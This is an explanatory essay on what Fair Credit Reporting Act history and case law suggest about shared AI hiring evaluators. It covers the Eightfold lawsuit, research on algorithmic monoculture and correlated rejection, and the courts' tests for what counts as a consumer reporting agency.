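# What credit bureau regulation teaches about AI evaluators shared by many deployers

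## Credit bureaus, shared AI evaluators and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the main United States law on companies that gather information about people and sell it to lenders, insurers, employers and landlords, who use it to decide on applications. The best known are the three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Others specialise in screening job applicants or tenants. Companies that sell AI screening software now hold a similar position, because one model can score applicants for many employers, landlords or lenders.

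A shared evaluator is a single model, score or database used to judge people for many independent organisations. A credit bureau's database and an AI vendor's model are both shared evaluators. The organisations that act on the judgements are the evaluator's deployers. Someone who does badly with one deployer may do badly with the next for the same reason, and may never find out why.

### One applicant and one borrower

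Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) is the complaint that two job applicants filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, a California vendor of hiring software. They allege that Eightfold builds a profile of each applicant, scores it and sends the result to employers, and that applicants have no chance to see or correct it. Erin Kistler, one of the two, says she has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. She says she has applied since 2022 for jobs at PayPal, Microsoft, Netflix and other Eightfold customers, including two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025, for which she applied through links with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address. She says none of her applications that went through Eightfold led to an interview.

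Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act does not apply to it, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Whether the Act applies was still unresolved in October, when Mills surveyed such cases in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

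Kistler has never seen a score, so she cannot show that a low one kept her from getting any of these jobs. Well-qualified people fail to get interviews at sought-after companies for many reasons. But her inability to tell whether a score was the reason is a large part of what she is suing over. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges that a different vendor's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). His experience is much the same, but his case rests on discrimination law and so raises different legal questions.

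In January 1969 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin told the Senate a story from a trade paper about a man whom banks kept turning down for loans, for no apparent reason (Congressional Record, 1969). The banks were relying on an unfavourable report from a computerised credit bureau. Some years before, the man had missed several car-loan payments after a severe injury. The lender had agreed to the delay, but the bureau's computer showed only that the payments were late. Each bank made its own decision but used the same incomplete record, so trying another bank did not help him.

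### How a credit report comes about

The process starts with furnishers, the companies that supply information about people to a bureau. A bank that issues credit cards, for example, typically sends the bureau a monthly electronic file with the balance, credit limit and payment status of each account. The fullest official description of the system is *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises the large bureaus. It reported about 10,000 furnishers and more than 1.3 billion accounts, with the ten largest furnishers supplying about 57% of the accounts. Furnishing was voluntary then and still was in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023). Lenders take part because they want to see one another's data, and because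 borrowers are more likely to pay on time if they know that a late payment may go on record.

The bureau then has to match each account to a person. It compares the name, address, Social Security number and date of birth on the account with its own files, which cover more than 200 million adults. It has no independent source to check a match against, and relatives with similar names at the same address can be hard to tell apart. Besides accounts, a file lists debts in collection, bankruptcies and the companies that have recently asked to see it, but not income or assets.

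Next, a formula turns the file into a number. The bureaus began selling such scores only in the late 1980s, and most of the ready-made scores that lenders buy come from FICO's models. The most common kind ranks people by the probability that they will fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. In an example that the CFPB reproduced, a single card payment 30 days late lowers a score of 780, on a scale from 300 to 850, by 90 to 110 points.

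The lender chooses the scoring model, pays for the report and the score, and makes the lending decision. FICO alone offered 49 models in 2012, so two lenders who buy from the same bureau may see different scores for the same person, even though both scores are based on the same file. Employers who order a credit report get a modified version with no score.

### How an AI screening product comes about

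An AI screening product can involve three companies. A foundation model provider trains a general-purpose model. A vendor builds a product on it, adding data about jobs and applicants. A deployer, such as an employer, enters its vacancies, receives scores or rankings, and decides whom to interview. One company can fill more than one role. For example, Kistler and Bhaumik describe Eightfold's language model as proprietary, which would make Eightfold both the vendor and the maker of the model.

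Kistler and Bhaumik base their account of how the product works on Eightfold's own technical and marketing material. The inputs include the applicant's résumé, professional information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, the employer's internal records, and data that Eightfold already holds on other applicants. First, a language model converts the applicant's profile and the job description into strings of numbers, with similar content getting similar numbers. The system can therefore treat a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer as similar, despite their different job titles. Second, the software calculates how far the applicant's skills overlap with the required ones, whether the seniority fits, how closely past employers resemble the hiring employer, and how much the applicant resembles people who have done well in the job. Third,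 another model combines these measures into a prediction. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions with known outcomes. The result is a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and the employer sees the applicants as a ranked list. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically look only at those near the top.

A Match Score is less like a credit score than it first appears. Eightfold describes it as a score for one person paired with one position, as the employer has set it up, rather than a rating of the person alone. Kistler could in principle score 4 for a job at PayPal and 2 for one at Microsoft. The employers share the model, the data behind it and perhaps parts of the profile. A closer comparison would be a bureau that uses one file to compute a different score for each lender.

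The sources of information differ too. In credit reporting, an entry about a loan comes from a particular company that keeps its own records, so someone can check the entry with that company. An AI vendor may collect facts from public web pages that nobody has agreed to keep accurate. Its model also contains patterns learned from other people's careers, and one of those patterns could cause an applicant to lose out even if every line of their profile is accurate.

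Credit reporting has no exact counterpart to a foundation model provider. The closest is probably FICO, which supplies a formula that the bureaus run on their own files. If several vendors build on one provider's model, employers who deliberately chose different vendors could still depend on the same model.

### Fact, score and decision rule

When a deployer wrongly rejects someone partly because of a shared evaluator, the error can be in a recorded fact, a score, or the deployer's rule for using them.

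A recorded fact is a statement that somebody can check against a document or a witness, such as that a payment was late, that a court convicted someone, or that an applicant holds a degree. Such a record can be wrong. Proxmire described a New York assemblyman who could not get credit because a bureau had confused him with another person, until he had telephoned the bureau repeatedly. A record can also be true but misleading, as when it showed the injured borrower's payments as late although the lender had agreed to wait.

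A score, like any other inference about someone's character or prospects, is a conclusion that a person or a model draws from such facts. Sometimes a correct score exists and the deployer receives a different one. Duane Morris, a law firm, describes a lawsuit over three weeks in spring 2022 when Equifax sent lenders scores that were off by 20 points or more. Other inferences have no correct value to look up. Eightfold's software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to a summary of the Kistler case in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). No document can settle whether an applicant is an introvert, or whether a score of 2.5 should have been a 4. A vendor can test its predictions against the later careers of thousands of people, but that will seldom prove whether the prediction about any one of them was right.

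The decision rule is what the deployer does with the information, such as rejecting everyone who scores below 3, reading only the top fifty applications, or refusing anyone with an arrest record. Proxmire described a Washington attorney who lost a chance at a job because a credit report mentioned two cases of intoxication from 20 years earlier. He objected that the entry should not have mattered after so long, and nothing in his account suggests that it was false.

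Different companies can fix errors in facts, scoring models and cut-offs. The furnisher or the bureau can correct a fact, but whoever built a flawed scoring model has to correct it, and only the employer can change its cut-off. Lawmakers encountered the distinction between facts and judgments early. In 1969 Oklahoma was the only state that regulated credit reporting. Its 1910 statute required anyone about to submit an "opinion" on a person's credit to retailers to mail that person a copy first. Proxmire pointed out that the statute did not cover facts: "Facts which turn out to be wrong can be as damaging as any opinion."

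### Why Congress acted

The historian Josh Lauer, in *Database Panic*, traces the alarm about credit bureaus to 1966, when hearings on a proposed federal data bank revealed how much the bureaus' private databases already held. When Proxmire introduced the bill that became the Act, he said that members of the main trade association kept files on more than 110 million people. One company, Retail Credit, had dossiers on 45 million, with notes on drinking, marital quarrels and "morals". Its investigators spent about 30 minutes on a typical case and got much of their material from neighbours.

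The secrecy of the reports troubled him as much as their errors. Until shortly before, Retail Credit's standard contract had forbidden its customers to tell people that it had reported on them. After an insurer turned down a Pennsylvania woman, it took repeated interviews for her to learn, through her husband, that a report had called her an alcoholic. Her husband said she had had no more than a dozen drinks in 20 years of marriage. Suing rarely helped, because most courts protected even a false report to a customer with a legitimate interest in it, unless the bureau had acted with malice.

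Proxmire also made an economic argument, which may be the part of his speech that has aged best. A bureau earns its money from creditors, so the time its staff spend reviewing a file with the person it describes is a cost, and a bureau that spends too much on this will lose business to a cheaper rival. Proxmire thought the bureau in the District of Columbia had one of the best consumer services in the country, and it spent 2% of its budget on that service. The same reasoning applies with little change to AI vendors, since employers pay Eightfold for evaluations whose consequences fall on applicants.

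His evidence on accuracy was much thinner. He admitted that nobody had done a definitive study, and many of his cases came from letters. But he argued that even if the files were 99% accurate, the remaining 1% would cover more than a million people.

Fear of computers was a separate theme throughout the debate. When the final text reached the House in October 1970, Representative Leonor Sullivan of Missouri warned that a person's life and character might be reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine" that could make someone unemployable. The Congressional Record (1970) contains her speech and complaints about the procedure, because the Senate had attached the measure to a bill on bank records and the House had never debated it separately. Representative Garry Brown of Michigan protested that the definitions, which Eightfold and its accusers are now arguing over, were so vague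 that nobody could be certain which companies the law covered.

Congress left some proposals out of the Act. Sullivan wanted agencies to notify people once that a file on them existed, before the file harmed them, but the Senate's negotiators refused. Proxmire's original bill would also have limited reports to items essential to their purpose. The Act as passed restricts the reporting of old information but has no general duty of relevance, so a true and recent entry can appear in every report on a person, even if it has little to do with the decision.

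### The duties

Maneesha Mithal, then an official of the Federal Trade Commission, outlined the general duties to a Senate subcommittee in 2013, and Kistler and Bhaumik go through those specific to employment. In the Act's language, bureaus and background-check companies are "consumer reporting agencies" and deployers are "users". The main duties today are these:

- An agency may supply reports only for purposes that the Act permits, such as decisions on credit, insurance or employment.
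- It must leave out most adverse items that are more than seven years old.
- It must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports.
- It must show people the information in their files when they ask.
- It must investigate an item that a person disputes, and correct it if it is wrong.
- A furnisher must correct information that it finds to be inaccurate or incomplete.
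- A deployer that turns someone down because of a report must tell that person so and explain how to get the report and dispute it.
- An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and must hand over a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it.

For many breaches of these duties, the person affected can sue for damages.

The Act dates from 1970, but Congress added the furnishers' duties and the special rules for employers in 1996. Amendments in 2003 gave people a free report every year from each nationwide bureau, the right to place fraud alerts on their files, and the right to take a dispute directly to the furnisher.

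The drafters of the Fair Credit Reporting Act had in mind companies that keep files on named people. An AI vendor may well keep such files, but a foundation model provider may have no file on Kistler and not know that she has applied for a job, even if its model influences how several employers evaluate her. Which of these duties fit a shared AI evaluator, and should each fall on the provider, the vendor or the deployer?

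## How one evaluator's errors turn into rejection everywhere

A person rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. That second chance helps less when both employers are likely to make the same decision, and sharing an evaluator makes that more likely.

### The arithmetic of ten applications

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 9,500. If they all act on one shared verdict, all ten reject the same 40% of applicants.

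Most real markets probably lie somewhere in between. A common way to model them is the beta-binomial distribution, in which each applicant has a personal probability of rejection, the same at every employer, and these probabilities vary around an average. Two parameters, α and β, set the average, α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two employers' decisions, 1/(α + β + 1). With α = 1.6 and β = 2.4, the average is still 40% and the correlation is 0.2. The chance of ten rejections becomes

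1.6/4 × 2.6/5 × 3.6/6 × … × 10.6/13 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%, about 156 times the figure for independent employers. Each fraction is the chance of one more rejection for someone whom all the earlier employers have turned down. It starts at 40%, rises to 52% after one rejection and reaches 82% after nine. The tenth employer need not know anything about the other nine. Someone with nine rejections is simply likely to be a person with a high probability of rejection.

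| How the ten employers decide | All ten reject | All ten accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| With a correlation of 0.2 | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| On one shared verdict | 40% | 60% |

The average applicant gets four rejections in every row of the table, but correlation concentrates those rejections on fewer people. A correlation of 0.2 would also be hard for any one company to notice, because two such employers would agree on about 62% of applicants, compared with 52% for two independent employers.

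Researchers call it systemic rejection when every organisation a person applies to rejects them. The independence baseline is the rate of systemic rejection that independent decisions would produce, which is 1 in 9,500 here. A rate above the baseline shows that decisions are correlated, but they may still be right, since any ten hospitals would reject a surgeon without a licence. Correlated errors are mistakes that fall on the same people more often than chance would produce, as when Equifax sent wrong scores to many lenders in 2022. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells a possible case from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. One employer after another turned down Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

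### Why employers might converge on one evaluator

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a shared hiring algorithm can hurt the employers who use it, even if it is better than their own recruiters.

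In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiters or a vendor's more accurate algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the list its rival has already used. Its own recruiters would have given it a second opinion, which is valuable because, in many models of ranking, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is on average a better hire than the second name on the same list.

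The firms may still choose the algorithm because each considers only its own gain. A firm that switches ranks candidates better, but if it picks first, it is also more likely to take the best person and leave its rival a poorer pool. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can end up with worse hires even when the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters. Under two conditions that several standard ranking models meet, there is always such an algorithm that each firm prefers whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

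The losses in their worked examples are small. In one, with two firms and three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had relied on recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire drops from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect does not occur under Plackett–Luce, a well-known ranking model, and if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, the firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

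Employers could therefore gradually move to one vendor and have little reason to regret it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's total includes only the quality of the people hired, not the harm rejection does to applicants.

### Measuring who fails everywhere

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed dividing the observed share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would produce. In the example of the ten employers, the ratio is about 156 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 3,800 when all ten rely on a single verdict. Because the measure adjusts for how often each system fails, very accurate models can still have a high ratio if their few errors fall on the same people.

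The researchers used this ratio to test whether systems with common parts fail the same people more often. On records of 1,000 German loans, models trained on the same borrowers shared more failures than models trained on different borrowers. Their error rates were almost identical, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The results on US census data were less consistent, but the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups and higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the shared failure.

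The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one test, models classified photographs of celebrities by whether they were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, failed on the same faces less often than models built from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. In tests with RoBERTa, an early language model, the amount of shared failure depended on how the model was adapted. Systems that kept the whole model unchanged and added one simple layer shared the most failures, as expected. But a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged produced about as much shared failure as one that adjusted them all.

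These were small models on tasks far from hiring or lending. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that two vendors will reject the same people just because both build on one provider's model. Whether they do may depend largely on what each vendor does with the model.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

The ten employers in the example each accept 60% of applicants. This is realistic for a first screening, but a company with five vacancies hires five people however many apply. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which firms have a fixed total number of places, fewer than the number of applicants. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with some random error. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score and so make the same error, while under polyculture each firm makes its own.

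The same number of people end up without a place whether firms use separate scores or one shared score. With separate scores, an applicant needs only one high score among many, so more people would clear any given bar. Firms therefore have to set the bar higher than they would with a shared score to avoid overfilling their places.

Monoculture changes who misses out. When many firms score applicants separately, and extreme errors are rare enough, an applicant's best score is a very good guide to their true value, so the people left over are nearly all the weakest applicants. With one shared score, a strong applicant who scores badly by chance is rejected everywhere, and a weaker one who scores well by chance gets in.

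Some applicants gain from monoculture. In the model, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because a score that is good enough for one firm is good enough for all. People who can send only a few applications gain relative to those who send many, because extra applications don't help if the score never changes.

Hedden and Raghavan (the same Raghavan as in the 2021 paper) go further and argue that systemic exclusion is not a sound objection to shared evaluators. Once the first employer hires the top-ranked candidate, the runner-up tops the second employer's list, so rejection by one employer does not imply rejection by all. In their view, comparing a shared cut-off with ten independent ones, as the arithmetic above does, tacitly assumes more jobs in the independent case. They also doubt that the same people would lose year after year, since a decent algorithm would account for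 new credentials and recent performance.

This seems right about the number of people without jobs. It applies less well to credit, because a lender can often lend to everyone who clears its cut-off. Ten lenders that judged applicants independently, at the same cut-offs, would probably leave fewer people without any loan than ten that shared one score. Even in hiring, a constant total does not help the strong applicant in Peng and Garg's model whom every firm judges by the same unlucky score. Kistler's complaint against Eightfold is about how software evaluated her, so it does not depend on whether someone else got each job.

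### Four million job applications

The most direct evidence comes from pymetrics, a vendor that judged job applicants by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of those employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

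Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend", and those who scored below got a "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got a "do not recommend", close to the 40% in the example above. The researchers count this as a rejection. They could not see what employers did with the results, but with an average of 2,404 applications for each position, recruiters probably read few of the applications marked "do not recommend".

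At least 42 Pymetrics models served positions at more than one employer. A person who applied to two employers using the same model got the same score twice, but this happened to very few applicants. Game results linked applications much more often, because Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore lose out under several different models during that time.

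To calculate how many people would be rejected everywhere by chance, the researchers used the Poisson-binomial distribution, which works like a series of coin tosses in which each coin has its own odds. An applicant's baseline chance of being rejected everywhere is the product of the rejection rates at the positions they applied to. If Ann applied to positions X, Y and Z, her baseline is the chance that three random applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected.

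Far more people were rejected for every position they applied to than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected at the average rejection rate. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about 0.02% expected. These comparisons are approximate because the study's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 would produce both results.

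The 4% represents only about 20 people, because just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The excess is not in doubt, because it appeared at every number of applications and more than 500,000 people applied more than once. But the study counts positions, and employers had an average of 11 each, so some people may have applied to the same company repeatedly. There is also a selection effect, because people tend to stop applying once they have a job. Those who reach a tenth application will therefore include an unusual number whom the software kept rejecting, and a baseline calculated from all applicants' rejection rates will be too low for this group.

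A simulation in the same study largely avoids that last problem. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored results through its models, which produced verdicts from 495 models for 939 people. Each of those people was recommended by at least 52 models.

Since nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers then limited each person to a more plausible range: the models that had judged that person, plus any model that had judged someone else assessed by one of those. This range averaged 145 models. When the researchers drew random sets of applications from it, each person had to apply to 25 positions to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In the real data, only 19 people made 20 or more applications. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter,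 so getting an interview would take even more applications.

The records also contained racial gaps that did not show in the pooled figures. US regulators look for "adverse impact", which in practice means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and that the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, which passes the test. But when the researchers tested positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants who had reported their race. An audit that combines data from a vendor's clients can therefore pass a product that has an adverse impact at particular employers.

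### Real differences or shared mistakes

The share of applicants rejected everywhere can exceed the independence baseline even when employers share no evaluator. Suppose that 20% of applicants are poorly suited to the work, and that each of ten employers independently rejects 80% of these and 30% of everyone else. Each employer still rejects 40% overall. All ten reject 2.1% of applicants, more than in the beta-binomial example with a correlation of 0.2, and almost all of them are poorly suited. The excess arises because each employer has separately and imperfectly noticed the same real difference between applicants, not because the employers share a mistake.

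This could explain some of the excess at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have done well in the jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues try to isolate the effect of the algorithms by comparing their results with an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of those companies probably used screening software too, but they did not all depend on one vendor. The number of applicants who heard back from nobody matched the number expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess over that baseline at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised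 algorithmic assessment.

The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kline, Rose and Walters wanted to isolate discrimination, so they made the résumés equally appealing to each employer. Even recruiters with consistent judgement therefore had no good reason to reject the same people. The experiment also generally did not send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person if they matched on name, race, gender, whether the applicant was over 40, and a handful of other traits. A fair test would have many independent recruiters assess the same real applicants, with all their differences, and systemic rejection might well exceed the baseline there too.

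The product's design is better evidence of shared error. Each person's results usually came from one session of play, so any bad luck in that session affected every model that used them. Some people will have played the games again after 330 days, and comparing their old and new scores would show how much of the correlation came from chance. Hedden and Raghavan expect a good algorithm to detect when an applicant improves, but under the 330-day rule, Pymetrics's models used no new results from an applicant until the period was over.

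Since the records end in 2022 and concern games, they say nothing directly about software that reads résumés with a language model.

### Mistakes that language models share

An employer that wanted an independent judgement might pick a vendor whose product runs on a different company's language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 350 models make different mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the test separately would also agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different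 companies.

Later work found a similar pattern among models that compare two answers and choose the better one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers, about the same as between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a less capable one with openly available weights. A buyer who wants an independent second opinion may therefore have to use a less accurate model.

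Average correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 3.3% of questions, although a standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. If errors about applicants cluster in the same way, a regulator who checked vendors two at a time could badly underestimate how many people are rejected by all of them.

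Other results show that the correlation depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 tasks of another kind and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Forecasts may exaggerate the similarity between models, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

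Faulty questions can have the same effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unknown quantities, so 30 models provided about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The paper lists similar training text, the way the questions were built, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes.

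### Language models as résumé screeners

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market of 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. If every employer had used the same model, 75% would have got none. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% still got none.

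Here too, some of those people may have been wrong for the job. Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings for 450 résumé-job pairs and found that the models tended to differ from the human rating in the same direction. But if the human rater misjudged a résumé, models that rated it correctly would all appear to make the same error.

They then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, and the results supported much of Peng and Garg's theory. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found a job got one nearer the top of their list. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chances in that case, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers ranked applicants at random. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared one model. They did best when each used one of the latest models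 from the five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but for employers their accuracy mattered more than variety.

Some evidence points the other way. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, Gorecki and Hardt found in 2025 that models differ from one another and that systematic exclusion without recourse is rare. How rare it looks depends on what counts as recourse. In the pymetrics simulation, everyone could get a recommendation somewhere, but some people would have had to submit far more applications than others.

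Post-training, the stage in which a company turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, may push models towards the same verdicts. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares the hiring decisions of ten families of models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models agree more about which applicants were good, which an employer would want. It also increased the share of applicants whom every model rejected, widened the differences in that share between demographic groups, and was associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants.

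Biases can also change direction across the market at about the same time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race or gender. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by about 1.9 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later favoured women or showed no gender gap, and favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, or showed no racial gap. Gaps of this size would be hard to detect at any one employer. But none of the newer models leaned the opposite way, so an applicant disadvantaged by one could not count on another provider's model to favour them.

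## Which companies the Act covers

If a shared evaluator marks someone down at one employer after another, that person has rights under the Act against the company behind it only if the company is a consumer reporting agency. Whether it is one depends on a definition that Congress wrote with credit bureaus and firms like Retail Credit in mind, not on how many people the company judges or how many mistakes it makes.

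### The two definitions

The Act defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" separately, but each definition depends on the other. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, and a consumer reporting agency has to work for the purpose of supplying consumer reports. Kistler and Bhaumik quote both in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. A company is a consumer reporting agency if it:

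- works for payment, or as a nonprofit cooperative;
- regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, as at least part of what it does; and
- does this for the purpose of supplying consumer reports to third parties.

What the company sends out is a consumer report if the information:

- bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living; and
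- serves as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that the Act lists, or the company expects it to or collected it partly for that use.

Much of this is easy to satisfy. A company needs only to assemble information or evaluate it, not both. "Employment" includes promotion, reassignment and keeping a job. Courts have also interpreted broadly what information bears on a person, counting a list of past employers, a list of old addresses and even just the label "high risk".

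A report is not a consumer report under the Act if it contains only the reporting company's own transactions or experiences with the person. The Act therefore doesn't cover a former boss who describes an employee's work to a new employer. It still covers a company that collects the boss's account and passes it on, because that company is reporting someone else's experience.

The purpose requirement keeps most borderline companies outside the Act. Because the two definitions refer to each other, courts have had to decide when a company has the purpose of supplying consumer reports, and two federal appeals courts have held that this depends on the company's intent.

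### Clear cases and near misses

A credit bureau meets every element because it gathers records every month and sells them to lenders for use in loan decisions. A company that searches court records for employers also meets every element, even if it starts a new search for each applicant, because neither definition requires a permanent database. An employer that searches the same court records to fill its own vacancy is not a consumer reporting agency, because it doesn't supply the results to anyone else.

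Whether the Act covers a company that scores people depends heavily on the kind of decision the score is used for. The Retail Equation gives shoppers a risk score, which stores use to decide whether to accept returned goods. This resembles a credit score in most ways, since an outside company turns a person's past behaviour into a number on which a business acts. But a shopper returning goods is not applying for credit, insurance or a job, and in 2022 a federal court in California ruled that the score was not a consumer report.

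LinkedIn's case is closer to hiring software. Tracee Sweet applied for a hospitality job through the site, interviewed, and was told she would be hired. The employer then called to say it had checked some references and changed its mind, though she had not given it any. She came to suspect that it had used Reference Search, a LinkedIn feature for paying subscribers. The feature showed a member's past employers and listed people in the searcher's own network who might have worked at the same companies at the same time. LinkedIn did not tell members when someone ran a search on them.

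Sweet and three others sued under the Act, and a magistrate judge dismissed the suit in the Northern District of California's *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015). The judge gave four reasons:

- The employment histories came from the members themselves, so they fell under the exclusion for first-hand experience.
- LinkedIn was not acting as a consumer reporting agency when it published those histories, because it was carrying out its members' own wish to share them.
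- The names of possible references said something about those people and about the searcher's contacts, but nothing about Sweet.
- Employers used the list to find people to ask, as they might use a company's telephone directory, and did not judge applicants by the list itself.

The ruling on first-hand experience is open to doubt. Sweet's years with a past employer were an experience between her and that employer, not between her and LinkedIn. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had applied the same reasoning to a bank that wanted to share what loan applicants had written about their dealings with other companies. The judge answered that LinkedIn members post their job histories so that LinkedIn will share them, while people don't fill in loan applications for that purpose.

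The arguments about references and telephone directories are more convincing, but they would not help an AI screening vendor much. A Match Score is about the applicant, and employers are meant to use the score itself when they choose whom to interview. Eightfold could benefit more from the argument that the Act does not cover a company that handles only information applicants chose to share.

### Who evaluates a person when software does the work

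A FICO score that a lender buys from a bureau is part of what a consumer reporting agency supplies. FICO is probably not a consumer reporting agency when it only provides the formula. FTC staff wrote in 2011 that a company does not assemble or evaluate anything if it only sells software that its customers use to process credit reports. The staff were writing about software sellers in general, and they relied on a 1997 letter based on the assumption that the seller would have no further connection with the information.

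Judges argued over that advice in a case about mortgages. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, buys home loans from lenders. It licenses them a program called Desktop Underwriter, which analyses a borrower's credit reports and shows the lender whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan. In 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home for less than they owed on it, with their creditor's agreement. Fannie Mae would not buy a new loan to a borrower for two years after such a "short sale", or for seven years after a foreclosure.

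The bureaus had no code for a short sale, and they used one of their payment codes inconsistently. Fannie Mae had programmed Desktop Underwriter to treat that code as a sign of foreclosure. Three of the eight reports that lenders ran on the couple therefore mentioned a foreclosure that had never happened. Two lenders turned them down even though Kristin Zabriskie had explained the mistake. The couple could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013, and a jury awarded them $30,000.

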